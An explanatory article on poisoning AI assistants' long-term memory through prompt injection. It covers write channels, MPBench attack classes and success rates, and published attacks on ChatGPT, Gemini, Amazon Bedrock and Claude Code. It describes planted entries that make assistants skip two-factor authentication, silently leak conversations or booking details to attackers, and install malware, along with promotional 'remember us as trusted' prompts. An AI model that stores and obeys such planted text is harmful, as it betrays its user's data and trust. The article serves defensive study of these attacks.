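# Prompt injection into an AI assistant's long-term memory, and the screening and human approval of memory writes

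## How an assistant's memory works and why outside text can reach it

An AI assistant is a program built around a large language model, which produces text by continuing the text it receives. Each conversation starts with a fresh context window, the stretch of text the model can process at one time, so the model on its own carries nothing over from earlier conversations. Many developers have therefore given their assistants a long-term memory, which is information the assistant stores outside the current conversation and can use in later ones. For example, a user who mentions a nut allergy in March does not have to mention it again in June.

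An assistant can store content from strangers as well as from its user, because it also reads email, web pages and shared documents on the user's behalf. Memory poisoning means getting false or hostile content into long-term memory so that it affects the assistant's later behaviour.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant that watches a worker's inbox and calendar and writes what it learns to memory. Someone sends the worker an email falsely saying that a colleague's address has changed, and the assistant stores the new address. Weeks later, the worker asks the assistant to send that colleague a message. The assistant uses the stored address, so the message goes to the person who sent the false email, without that person having broken into any account.

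But a good assistant ought to store changed addresses. Torres and colleagues measured the usefulness of their test assistants partly with questions and tasks that depended on details that had changed during a simulated work week, such as an extended deadline. An assistant that never learned anything from email would be safe from the false address, but it would also miss real changes of address.

### What an assistant stores

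*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides long-term memory into three types. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the surroundings, such as preferences, company policies or a colleague's address. Experience memory records past actions and their outcomes so that the assistant can repeat what worked. For example, an entry might note that the assistant sent last month's contract to a certain address without an error. Procedural memory holds sets of steps that the assistant loads and follows when a matching task comes up, such as a routine for sending out contracts that includes copying in the colleague.

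Dash and colleagues consider procedural memory the higher-impact target, because a procedure directly governs what the assistant does, while a fact only informs its reasoning. That seems generally right, but the difference in impact can be small. For example, if a task needs an address, one wrong address in factual memory is enough to misdirect a message.

Other classifications overlap with this one. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) also lists factual and experiential memory, but its third type is working memory, which manages information during a single task. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) describes an older scheme from cognitive psychology with working, episodic, semantic and procedural memory. In that scheme, semantic memory roughly matches factual memory, and episodic memory, a record of dated events, roughly matches experience memory. Working memory lasts only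 for the current task or conversation, so an attacker who wants to influence later conversations has to target one of the lasting kinds.

### Who does the writing

Assistants follow two main designs. In one, the assistant calls a memory tool during a conversation. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a documentation page for developers building on its Claude models, describes a directory of files that the model can create, read, edit and delete. Anthropic automatically adds an instruction telling the model to check this directory before doing anything else. The model only requests file operations, and the developer's application carries them out. Other software can therefore inspect an entry while it is still a proposed memory, one that the system intends to store but has not yet committed.

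In the other design, a separate process called a memory manager processes conversations and selects what to store. Mem0, a memory system that developers can attach to an assistant, works this way. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, point out that such a process consolidates memories asynchronously, so the assistant has already taken in the hostile text by the time the manager runs. The manager's output can still be checked before it is stored, but that is too late to keep the text out of the conversation.

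Consumer assistants have moved towards saving memories in the background. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of a 2026 redesign, ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, saved entries only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a user's request to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming, which draws on many past conversations and needs no explicit request. The 2026 version builds the whole memory system on that process. Glennon's *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It*, a guide for users at Syracuse University, describes a similar arrangement in Anthropic's Claude app, which extracts details after each chat and keeps them as a running summary.

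OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, files and content from connected apps such as Gmail among the material that ChatGPT's memory can draw on, depending on plan and region. Most of the text in a mailbox is written by people other than its owner, so the sources for memory now include outside text. This does not mean that any email can add an entry to ChatGPT's memory.

### The write and the later answer in symbols

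Pulipaka and colleagues capture both designs in two short equations. The first describes the conversation in which the system saves something:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

M is the memory store before the conversation, and M′ is the store afterwards. U = (q, d) is the input to the assistant, where q is the user's request and d is any material that comes with it, such as an email or a web page. W is the writing mechanism, which can be the assistant with its memory tool or a separate memory manager. W also takes M as an input, because what to save may depend on what is already stored. The union symbol, ∪, means that the new entries are added to the old ones.

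In the changed-address example, q might be a request to go through the morning's mail, d is the false email, and W(U, M) is a single entry giving the colleague's new address.

The second equation describes a later conversation:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

U′ is the new input, here the request to send the colleague a message. R is the retrieval mechanism, which picks entries from M′ based on that request. G is the language model, which generates a response from the request and the retrieved entries. y is that response, either an answer on the screen or an email that is sent.

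The email d appears in the first equation but not the second, so it can affect y only through M′. Someone who searches the second conversation for hostile material will find a normal request from the user and an entry from the assistant's own memory.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested three forms of R. In the first, a similarity search turns the request and every stored entry into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the K entries closest to the request. In the second, a separate model chooses the relevant entries. In the third, the system places every entry in the context window, so an attacker's stored entry is always included. With a similarity search, the false address will tend to be retrieved when the user writes to that colleague but not when she asks about the weather.

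The union sign only represents adding entries, but real systems also change and delete them. Anthropic's tool, for example, has a command that replaces text in a file. If the assistant adds the colleague's new address beside the old one, the conflict is a clue that one of them may be false. If it overwrites the old address, nothing left in the store contradicts the false one.

### Why the model does not keep instructions and data apart

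Indirect prompt injection is text placed in outside content that a model treats as an instruction when it reads that content. The user may never see this text, whereas in direct prompt injection somebody types the hostile instruction into the assistant. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists emails, web pages, documents and metadata among the places where indirect injections can appear.

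An assistant is vulnerable because its language model receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the email and any retrieved memories as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Nothing in the structure of that sequence prevents a sentence in an email from working as a command, a problem Dash and colleagues call instruction-data boundary blindness. Database programmers solved a related problem by sending commands and data separately, so that a customer's name can never run as a command. A developer can put labels around an email to mark it as untrusted and train a model to respect them. But the labels are also tokens in the same sequence, and whether the model respects them depends on what it has learned.

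Dash and colleagues describe a second weakness, which may matter even more for memory. When text from several sources shares a context window, the model cannot reliably tell which source a statement came from. An assistant might therefore turn "an unknown sender claims that the colleague has moved" into "the colleague's address is now this one". Once stored without a record of its origin, that sentence looks like any other fact. Dash and colleagues write that current systems have no robust way to track where stored entries came from, and that later retrieval treats those entries as trusted knowledge.

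An email about a changed address need not contain an instruction. Torres and colleagues distinguish directive payloads, which give orders, from descriptive ones, which state false facts or make polite requests. A directive payload fits the usual definition of indirect prompt injection. A false statement alone fits it poorly, since the assistant may store it because it looks useful, just as it stores true statements. Memory poisoning therefore overlaps with prompt injection but is not a special case of it, and a filter that looks for commands may miss it.

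### What persistence changes

Ordinary prompt injection works only while the hostile text is in the context window, so an attacker who wants to affect the model again has to get the text in front of it again. Dash and colleagues write that memory poisoning "requires only one successful write". After that, the assistant's own retrieval mechanism brings the content back without further action by the attacker.

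Suppose, for illustration, that the false address has a one in five chance of misdirecting each message to the colleague, independently of the others. Over ten messages, the chance that at least one is misdirected is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. In practice the messages are hardly independent, since a system that retrieves an entry for one request will probably retrieve it for a similar one. Still, a modest risk per conversation can become a large one over the life of an entry.

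The user may also have little reason to look for a planted memory. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) studies emails designed to change what a personal assistant stores without any sign of the change in its visible reply. The memory may also remain after its source is removed, since OpenAI tells its users that deleting a chat does not automatically delete a separate memory saved from it.

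An injected memory entry may not last. Depending on the design, the assistant may condense it until the hostile detail is lost, merge it with another entry, or replace it with something newer. An entry that remains does no harm unless a later request retrieves it.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do. Pulipaka and colleagues, Torres and colleagues, and Dash and colleagues use similar ones. They assume that the attacker controls some content the assistant will read, such as an email, a web page or a shared document. The attacker cannot access the user's account, read or edit the memory store, or change the system prompt, and is absent from the later conversation. Dash and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not know which model the assistant runs on.

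These assumptions are modest, which makes the attack worrying. It works even with strong passwords and a well-isolated database. Earlier research often assumed a more capable attacker. Torres and colleagues criticise two well-known attacks on these grounds, AgentPoison for needing access to the memory store and MINJA for needing direct interaction with the assistant. Dash and colleagues leave out memory stores that several users share, where one careless or hostile user could plant an entry for everyone, so we can conclude little about those settings from results under the modest threat model.

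Attackers within the modest model differ in what they know. An outsider may have only a company's website and professional networking profiles. An employee, contractor or supplier knows who works with whom and on which project, and Torres and colleagues expect such a person to write a more convincing email. An attacker using the false address would need some of this knowledge, at least the name of a colleague the user writes to.

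The aims of these attacks vary more widely than the address case suggests. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of a marketing page that makes an assistant remember a preference for one brand of drinks, which would bias later shopping advice. They also give the example of a memory that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain server.

### Three steps, and where a defence can act

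An attack succeeds only if the system writes the attacker's content to memory, a later conversation retrieves it, and the model then uses it in a response that serves the attacker's purpose. Pulipaka and colleagues score each step 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and they define the attack's success as the product of the three scores. One failed step makes the product 0, so a defence that worked perfectly at any one step would be enough.

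No such defence is available, so each step has to be measured separately. The write rate is the share of attempts in which the system stores the attacker's content. The retrieval rate and the use rate are shares of later sessions, and they mean little unless the reader knows which sessions were counted. A use rate of 80 per cent among sessions that retrieved the entry is a much weaker result for the attacker than 80 per cent of all sessions.

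Defences can act at several points along this chain:

- **Before or during reading.** A screen, meaning an automatic check, can examine the email before the assistant processes it, or the developer can mark outside text as untrusted.
- **At the write.** A screen can examine the proposed memory, and an approval gate can hold it back until a person accepts it.
- **At retrieval.** A second screen can examine stored entries before they enter the context window. Torres and colleagues pair a check of this kind with one at the write, so that an entry which slips past the first still has to pass the second.
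- **At use.** The assistant can ask for confirmation before it acts, for example when it is about to write to an address that it has never used before.

If the assistant asks for confirmation before acting on a memory, the user could catch the false address even after every earlier check had failed. This would not expose the false brand preference, because slanted shopping advice involves no action to confirm.

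## The routes by which planted text becomes a memory

A write channel is a route by which content in a conversation becomes a stored memory. Dash and colleagues describe four, and for each they separate what triggers the write from what decides its content. They call a write direct when the assistant copies down an entry dictated by an instruction, and inferred when the model decides what to save. Three of the four channels are inferred, so an attacker who uses them has to influence the model's judgement.

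Dash and colleagues tested attacks on OpenClaw and HERMES, two assistants that can read files and email, browse the web and run programs for their users. Peter Steinberger first released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. HERMES is from the AI company Nous Research.

### The four channels

The simplest channel is an explicit instruction. In an example from OpenClaw's documentation page *Memory overview*, a user asks the assistant to remember a preference for the programming language TypeScript, and the assistant writes a note to a file. The instruction both triggers the write and supplies its content, so the model has nothing to decide. A model may also follow such an instruction when it comes from a stranger. In the changed-address example, the false email would ask the assistant to remember the new address for future messages. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis,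 describes a case where an attacker gets OpenClaw to append a fabricated rule to its persistent memory.

The next channel is a standing policy in the system prompt that tells the model to save useful information as it works. Any incoming content can trigger a write if the model judges that it fits the policy. According to Nous Research's documentation page *Persistent Memory*, HERMES saves preferences, corrections, project conventions and facts about its environment without being asked. The changed-address email can enter memory this way without containing a command.

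Compaction condenses a long conversation and writes to memory when the conversation nears the limit of the context window or the session ends. The compaction prompt and the model's summarising determine what is kept in memory. OpenClaw by default runs a silent turn before compaction that reminds the assistant to save important context to a memory file. An email that the assistant read an hour earlier can therefore enter memory when nobody is discussing it.

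In the last channel, the assistant turns a finished task into a skill, a written procedure that it keeps in procedural memory. It does this because of how the task went, for example when it found a new workflow, recovered from an error, was corrected by the user or simply succeeded. The skill contains the steps the assistant judges worth repeating. If it has just sent a contract to the false address and received no error, the skill it writes for sending contracts may include that address.

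The same email can therefore reach memory by any of the four channels. Training a model to ignore the word "remember" in emails deals with explicit instructions, but the false address can still get in through a summary or a skill. The channel also depends on who started the write. If the user asks for a skill, Dash and colleagues count the write as an explicit instruction, even though it produces the same kind of file.

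Their scheme fits less well when a background process writes the memory. After some turns, HERMES runs a review that can save a memory or update a skill unprompted. The review chooses content much as a standing policy does, and the system decides when to run it, as with compaction.

### Nine weaknesses and a missing check

Dash and colleagues trace the channels to nine weaknesses in the model, the prompts that govern memory, and the architecture of the surrounding software.

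| Level | Weakness | Channels affected |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model does not separate instructions from data | Explicit instruction |
| Model | The model loses track of which source a statement came from | Standing policy, compaction |
| Prompt | The policy on what to save is vague | Standing policy |
| Prompt | The compaction prompt does not distinguish trusted from untrusted sources | Compaction |
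| Architecture | Nothing checks an entry between the decision to store it and storage | Explicit instruction, standing policy, compaction |
| Architecture | All sources share one context window | Explicit instruction, standing policy, compaction |
| Architecture | Outside text can affect when compaction starts | Compaction |
| Architecture | Nothing checks a new skill before storage | Skill creation |
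| Architecture | The assistant builds later revisions on a poisoned skill | Skill creation |

The version of OpenClaw that Dash and colleagues examined told the model to save "relevant or important information". An attacker doesn't have to break a policy this vague, since a false statement can satisfy it. But the vagueness is hard to avoid. A narrower rule would give an attacker fewer opportunities, but it would also miss useful facts that the developer did not foresee.

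An attacker can exploit the timing of compaction as well as its content. Documents that other people wrote help fill the conversation, so someone who supplies a long one can trigger compaction sooner, while the hostile text is still in the context window.

The last weakness in the table applies to assistants that revise their own skills, as HERMES does. Each time the assistant runs a skill, it treats the steps that ran without an error as validated. This includes a hostile step that sends a contract to a stranger's address, because sending it produces no error. Later steps may also depend on the hostile step's output, so the procedure could become harder to repair the longer the assistant uses it.

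The most important gap for defences is the missing check between decision and storage: the software saves whatever the model decides to save. Dash and colleagues list the missing check on skills separately but describe the two gaps as structurally equivalent, and together they cover all four channels. Nobody has a general fix for the model's failure to separate instructions from data, but developers can add a check before storage today with ordinary software. Deciding what the check should reject is harder, because the false address and a real change of address look the same in text.

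Both developers now document some protection at this point. Nous Research states that HERMES scans each entry for patterns of prompt injection and data theft before accepting it. HERMES can also hold every write until the user approves it, but this setting is off by default. Unless the user turns it on, a false statement that matches none of the patterns would go straight into memory.

OpenClaw relies more on recording where memories come from. It assigns each entry in its memory index to one of four origins: the owner, the assistant, untrusted outside content, or the system's own scaffolding. According to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion*, if the assistant edits its main memory file in a turn that also involved results from the network, the software marks the file as untrusted and stops loading it automatically. This happens after the write, so the false entry is still on disk.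 The mark applies to the whole file, so true entries also stop loading automatically. OpenClaw's developers caution that controls of this kind do not make it immune to every poisoning attack.

In an earlier design, OpenClaw saved each new skill as a pending proposal, which the assistant did not run until the user accepted it. OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* describes the current default, in which a security scanner can block a change, but any change that passes takes effect at once. The software keeps the previous version so the user can undo the change. Users can still choose to review drafts from background learning before they take effect. Nous Research's *Skills System* describes a similar arrangement in HERMES, where skills need approval only if the user has turned that requirement on.

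### Six classes of attack

Dash and colleagues sort attacks into six classes by the weakness they exploit. In explicit command insertion, the attacker puts an instruction to remember something in outside text. In conditional command insertion, the instruction takes effect when the user says something they are likely to say, such as "yes". The assistant summarises the document and asks a question, the user agrees to whatever the question seems to be about, and the assistant saves the planted entry. The write therefore appears to follow from the user's consent.

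In salience-driven compaction poisoning, the attacker repeats a claim, in the same words or different ones, because a model that summarises a long conversation tends to treat repeated claims as important. The test cases for this class repeat the claim at least three times and spread the repetitions through the text so that no single sentence stands out.

In policy-conformant fact injection, the attacker plants a false statement in a form that fits the assistant's standing policy on what to remember. The statement can be about the world, such as a company procedure, or about the user, such as a supposed preference. The changed-address email is an example.

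The remaining two classes target what the assistant learns from its own work. False precedent insertion supplies a made-up record of a successful task, in the format the assistant uses for its experience memory. Skill-procedure insertion gets a hostile step into a task that the assistant then writes up as a skill. Dash and colleagues give nearly the same example text for both classes, a log of a data-processing setup that includes fetching a file from the attacker's server. The attack is a false precedent insertion if the assistant files the log under past experience, and a skill-procedure insertion if it turns the log into a procedure. The class therefore depends partly on what the assistant does with the text, which an attacker may not know in advance.

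### Strong and weak signals

A strong-signal attack contains commands, triggers or other patterns that software could detect in the text. A weak-signal attack looks like ordinary information.

Dash and colleagues illustrate the difference with two examples. In the strong-signal example, a web page contains an instruction to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor authentication, the second login step that many services require. The assistant saves this as a preference and skips the step in later sessions. In the weak-signal example, a network administration document includes the statement that re-entering a password at a given web address is standard procedure for staying connected to the wireless network. The address belongs to the attacker. The assistant saves the statement as network policy and may later pass it on to a user whose connection has dropped.

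The web page about two-factor authentication contains several of the four kinds of clue that Dash and colleagues say often appear in explicit commands: verbs such as "remember", direct references to memory, claims about what the user prefers, and phrases such as "from now on". The network document contains none of these. Thousands of legitimate documents have sentences of the same form, so a check can identify this one as false only if it has access to the organisation's real network policy, or at least a list of its web addresses. When Dash and colleagues ran four prompt injection detectors on their test cases, every detector flagged a smaller share of the weak-signal attacks than of the explicit commands.

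They class explicit commands, conditional commands and compaction poisoning as strong-signal, and the other three classes as weak-signal. The strong-signal label is questionable for compaction poisoning, because their example consists of short statements that the second login step is unnecessary, none of which is a command. The test cases in this class also range from imperative phrasing to claims that blend into the surrounding prose. Results for strong-signal attacks as a group therefore cover some text that a filter for commands would probably miss.

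### The MPBench experiment

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases, to measure how often the attacks work. Each attack class has 600 cases except skill-procedure insertion, which has 240. They also made 2,997 harmless examples for testing detectors. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, filled in the variable parts of a template for each case, and the researchers spot-checked the results. The cases cover file operations, web browsing, email, calendars, Slack, running scripts and using skills. The attackers' goals include stealing passwords, leaking data, slanting recommendations and bypassing login checks.

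Each test has two sessions so that the researchers can see whether a memory affects anything after the session in which the hostile text appears. In the first session, the assistant carries out a task that involves the hostile text. A separate language model, acting as a judge, then compares the entries in memory with the instruction the attacker wanted to plant, counting a paraphrase as a match. In the second session, a user asks a related question, and the judge decides whether the assistant's response reflects the planted instruction. The researchers checked a random sample of the judge's decisions against human ones.

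The researchers computed the write rate over all cases, but the use rate only over cases where the write succeeded. They call the use rate "retrieval success", but it measures whether the assistant acts on the false entry. The attack counts as a failure if the assistant retrieves the entry and ignores it, or never retrieves it.

Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that ended in changed behaviour:

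end-to-end rate = write rate × use rate given a successful write

The table gives the published rates in per cent. The end-to-end columns are the products.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: write | OpenClaw: use, given a write | OpenClaw: end to end | HERMES: write | HERMES: use, given a write | HERMES: end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25 | 44.23 | 8.1 | 42.67 | 86.33 | 36.8 |
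| Conditional command | 67.89 | 13.79 | 9.4 | 76.00 | 92.76 | 70.5 |
| Compaction poisoning | 45.10 | 11.31 | 5.1 | 85.17 | 69.86 | 59.5 |
| False fact | 8.33 | 5.93 | 0.5 | 64.50 | 42.12 | 27.2 |
| False precedent | 31.67 | 11.72 | 3.7 | 73.33 | 35.45 | 26.0 |
| Skill insertion | – | – | – | 58.33 | 61.67 | 36.0 |
| Average over classes | 34.25 | 17.40 | 5.3 | 66.67 | 64.70 | 42.7 |

The averages give each class equal weight. OpenClaw has no figures for skill insertion because the tested version did not turn tasks into skills. Excluding that class from HERMES's averages barely changes them.

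With conditional commands, OpenClaw stored the planted entry in about 68 of every 100 attempts and HERMES in about 76. But OpenClaw later acted on the entry in only about 9 of every 100 attempts, compared with about 70 for HERMES. Comparing the two assistants by write rate alone would therefore miss most of the difference in their vulnerability.

The ranking of attacks also depends on which rate is used. On OpenClaw, conditional commands reached memory almost four times as often as explicit ones, but the two had similar end-to-end rates. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark that also uses OpenClaw and HERMES, avoids this problem by reporting an end-to-end rate over all cases alongside separate rates for writing and later harm.

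A plain command to remember something was among the less successful ways of getting text into memory, and on HERMES it had the lowest write rate of all six classes. The model may have learned to disregard obvious orders in outside text, while a conditional command may look more legitimate because it takes effect only after a real reply from the user. Dash and colleagues did not test this explanation.

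HERMES stored weak-signal attacks about as often as strong-signal ones, at averages of roughly 65 and 68 per cent. Once stored, the weak-signal entries changed its behaviour in about 46 per cent of cases, compared with 83 per cent for the strong-signal entries. A stored fact affects behaviour only if the assistant sees how it applies, whereas a stored command specifies what to do. Even so, the false facts succeeded in more than a quarter of all attempts, which is still a serious problem.

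### Why the two assistants differed

Dash and colleagues attribute much of the gap to write policy, since HERMES saves information more readily than OpenClaw. The difference is clearest for false facts, which HERMES stored almost eight times as often as OpenClaw. Whether a false fact is stored depends entirely on the model deciding that it is worth keeping.

They also point to HERMES's low compaction threshold of 2,200 characters, which hostile text can easily reach. Nous Research instead describes that figure as a cap on the size of one memory file. If an entry would exceed the cap, the assistant gets an error and has to shorten or delete older entries before it tries again. This documentation may describe a later version than the one in the experiment. If HERMES already worked this way during the experiment, the cap would explain less of its high write rate, but a planted entry could push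 out a true one.

Averaged over the classes, HERMES stored planted content about twice as often as OpenClaw and was nearly four times as likely to act on it once stored. HERMES copies its memory files into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a planted entry is in the context window whatever the user asks about, and it sits beside the developer's own instructions, which the model has learned to follow. Skills are an exception, since HERMES loads the full text of a skill only when a task seems to need it.

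An earlier edition of OpenClaw's *Memory overview* states that the assistant loads its main memory file at the start of every direct-message session, along with notes from that day and the day before. Dash and colleagues write that OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the assistant chooses to call a search tool, which therefore cannot be quite right for every configuration. An entry in the main file should have been about as visible as one in HERMES. Perhaps the planted entries mostly ended up elsewhere, or the tests ran in a setting where the files did not load.

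Automatic loading makes an assistant more likely to use true entries, such as a user's nut allergy, but also more likely to use false ones. Dash and colleagues conclude that assistants which write and retrieve more freely are easier to poison. Their results are consistent with this, but they come from two assistants that differ in many ways. A stronger test would change one setting, such as automatic loading, in a single assistant and also measure how often it still recalled true entries.

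### Limits of the experiment

Both assistants ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. This makes the comparison between them fairer, but it doesn't show how much the rates depend on that model. Another model might be better at noticing commands in outside text, or more likely to save what it reads. Later benchmarks are broader. *MemSecBench* runs the same two assistants on three other models and with four memory systems, and Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, assembled 1,227 cases that they validated by hand. Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, found that all five memory systems they tested were susceptible, though the later effects varied widely.

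The hostile text also reached the assistant in a partly artificial way. For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers put it in a labelled block next to the user's request and told the assistant to treat the block as untrusted outside data. In real use, the assistant would fetch the email or page through a tool, possibly among many others and without such a warning. The warning may have made the attacks less successful, but the assistant was certain to receive the hostile text, which an outside attacker cannot count on. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

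The use rates need a similar qualification, because every follow-up session contained a question related to the planted entry. They apply only when the subject comes up. The false address might stay in memory for months before the user next writes to that colleague, and an attacker who cannot see the user's calendar cannot know when that will be.

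## Memory poisoning in products people use

Dash and colleagues ran their attacks on test installations of two assistants. Evidence about products already in use comes from demonstrations and from observations in the wild. In a demonstration, a security researcher attacks an account they control and publishes the result. A demonstration can cover every step from the hostile text to the later harm, but only for one version of the product, and it rarely gives a success rate. An observation in the wild is a record of someone else's attempt, such as a link in an email. It shows that people are trying the technique, but the observer usually cannot see whether an assistant stored anything.

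### ChatGPT

Security researcher Johann Rehberger tested ChatGPT's memory in 2024, soon after OpenAI introduced it. *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes three ways to get outside text into a conversation: a Google document opened through a connected app, an uploaded image and a web page.

The prompt injections in the document and the image both worked. ChatGPT saved each bullet point in the document as a separate memory and used the false information in a new conversation. Rehberger could plant dozens of entries at once and also make ChatGPT delete all its stored memories.

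The attack through a web page failed at first because ChatGPT read the page but would not call the memory tool. Rehberger then used less direct instructions and got a few memory writes through, though not reliably. He concluded that OpenAI was relying on a language model to recognise the attack. If the software had disabled the memory tool once outside text was in the conversation, rewording the instructions would not have helped.

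When ChatGPT saved something to memory, it displayed the notice "Memory updated", which the user could click to see the entry. Users who checked the notice could therefore see what had been saved, but only after the write had happened.

Rehberger reported the problem in May 2024. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger objected that outside text could change a user's stored data and so affect all future conversations. His view seems right, since the user suffers the same damage whether the fault lies in the model or in the software around it.

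In June, Rehberger sent OpenAI a demonstration with a more serious effect, which he describes in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. A website made ChatGPT's Mac app save an instruction to leak the user's conversations. In later conversations, the app kept loading an invisible image from a server he controlled, and each request for the image carried the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies.

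Rehberger had reported this way of leaking data in April 2023, before ChatGPT had a memory feature. OpenAI added a partial fix that December, but only to the web version. Memory made the remaining flaw much worse, because one visit to a hostile page could now expose every later conversation.

OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September 2024. It had made memory available to free accounts at the start of that month, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). The fix stopped the leak but did not prevent websites or documents from storing arbitrary memories, as Rehberger warned.

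The security company Tenable later found a way around a newer protection. OpenAI had a separate model, SearchGPT, read web pages without access to the user's memories, but Tenable got SearchGPT to pass instructions on to ChatGPT in its output. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* warns that an attacker could put text that triggers this in the comments on a popular site and wait for someone to ask for a summary. Tenable first contacted OpenAI in December 2024, and OpenAI had not deployed a solution when Tenable published the advisory.

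*ZombieAgent*, a demonstration by another security company, Radware, used a shared file to write instructions into ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT then leaked data before each answer to the user. OpenAI has since rebuilt ChatGPT's memory around background processing, so these results may not hold for the current version.

### Gemini

Google had already protected Gemini against the simplest form of the attack by generally preventing it from calling sensitive tools, including its memory tool, while it was processing outside text. In *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (Embrace The Red, 2025), Rehberger describes getting around this by delaying the write until the user replied, as the conditional commands in MPBench do.

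Rehberger uploaded a document about Albert Einstein with instructions hidden in it and asked Gemini for a summary. The summary ended with an offer to tell him more. When he accepted, Gemini treated his reply as a request to save the details supplied by the attacker, and stored that he was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. He then asked Gemini how old he was, to confirm that it was using the false entry.

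The user had some chance of noticing the attack, because the summary included the condition for the memory write and Gemini displayed a notice with a link to the saved information when it used the memory tool. But Rehberger expects hidden instructions to become harder to spot as models produce longer responses.

Rehberger reported the attack in December 2024, more than a year after he reported the underlying technique. Google rated both its likelihood and its impact as low. The attack is less likely to succeed because the user has to open a hostile document and then continue the conversation. But "yes" is a very common reply, and a plausible false entry could do far more damage than a wrong age. Google said it might fix the problem later. Rehberger promised to add any news to his post, but it contains no updates.

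Google had responded to Rehberger's earlier work on Gemini much as OpenAI did to his work on the Mac app. Techzine reported that Google restricted the links Gemini could display, which blocked the known way to leak data, but took no further steps against delayed instructions.

Rehberger recommends that an assistant ask the user to confirm each new memory. The confirmation would have to display the entry itself, because the user in his attack had already said yes, but to a question about Einstein.

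### Amazon Bedrock

In Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025), Royce Lu and Jay Chen describe an attack on a travel chatbot they built with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service developers use to build their own assistants. The chatbot could book trips and read web pages, and each user had a separate memory.

The attack began with a web page about national parks that contained hidden instructions. When the user asked the chatbot to read the page, it gave a normal answer. The hidden text targeted a later step, in which a language model summarises the finished session for memory. That model copied the instructions into its summary under an invented heading, "validation goal", and Bedrock stored the whole summary. Amazon's default prompt for this step told the model never to forget any detail of the conversation, which probably made it more likely to copy the instructions.

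In the demonstration, the user came back several days later to book a trip. Bedrock placed the stored summary among the chatbot's system instructions, as it does at the start of every session. The chatbot booked the trip and, without telling the user, sent the details to the attacker's server. Developers can keep these summaries, and any instructions planted in them, for up to 365 days.

Amazon welcomed the research but considered the problem easy to mitigate with Bedrock Guardrails, an optional set of filters that includes one for prompt attacks. Lu and Chen had left Guardrails off, and they agreed that turning it on could stop this particular attack. They also stressed that they had not found a vulnerability in Bedrock itself. A chatbot's protection therefore depends on the settings its developer chooses.

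Lu and Chen reported no test with Guardrails on, so their work does not show how well the filter blocks a reworded attack. Their employer, Palo Alto Networks, also sells a filter for prompt attacks, so both it and the maker of Guardrails had a commercial reason to speak well of such products.

### Assistants that keep memory in files

Coding assistants often keep their memories and standing instructions in ordinary files on the user's computer. Any program that can edit those files can change what the assistant remembers without having to influence the model.

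Cisco researchers demonstrated memory poisoning on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in an attack they called MemoryTrap. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes the attack. The user downloads a software project, Claude Code detects missing packages and suggests installing them, and the user approves. The attacker's content then reaches Claude Code's memory and its global hooks, commands that run automatically at certain points. From there it affects other projects, even after the computer restarts.

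Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. This gave a planted memory less authority over the model, but would not by itself stop a hostile package from editing the memory file. The user in this attack approved the installation of some packages, but the request did not mention memory.

TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes a related case, in which the company Forever Security found a hostile file named AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder. Coding assistants read files with this name as standing instructions. The file looked like engineering notes, but it told the assistant to install malware and steal login tokens.

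Forever Security said it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. The company could not establish how the file arrived, but suspected that a compromised website had caused the browser to download it. It reproduced the attack with both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

This is the clearest sign of criminal intent among these reports, although it rests on one company's account. The assistant did not write the file, so this is not quite memory poisoning, and a check on memory writes would not have examined it.

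### Promotional links in the wild

In February 2026 Microsoft published a study of attempts to plant memories in people's AI assistants. Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button, a link that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. Microsoft found that some of these prompts contained a request for a summary followed by an instruction to remember the company behind the site as a trusted source.

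Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They identified 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All came from real businesses promoting themselves, not from hackers or scammers. One of the businesses sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were written to store whole passages of marketing copy, including lists of product features.

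The companies did not need much skill to make the buttons. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools that generate them, such as a software package called CiteMET. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to get a website cited more often in AI responses, much as search engine optimization firms sell higher search rankings.

Biased advice about health or money can still do harm, and several of the prompts promoted sites on those subjects. Microsoft also points out that many of the sites have public comments. An assistant that has stored a site as an authority may trust the comments on it too.

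Unlike the email and web page attacks, these links deliver their text as the user's own message, so training a model to distrust instructions in outside content does not help. In that respect the technique is closer to direct prompt injection, even though the user clicked a button instead of writing the prompt.

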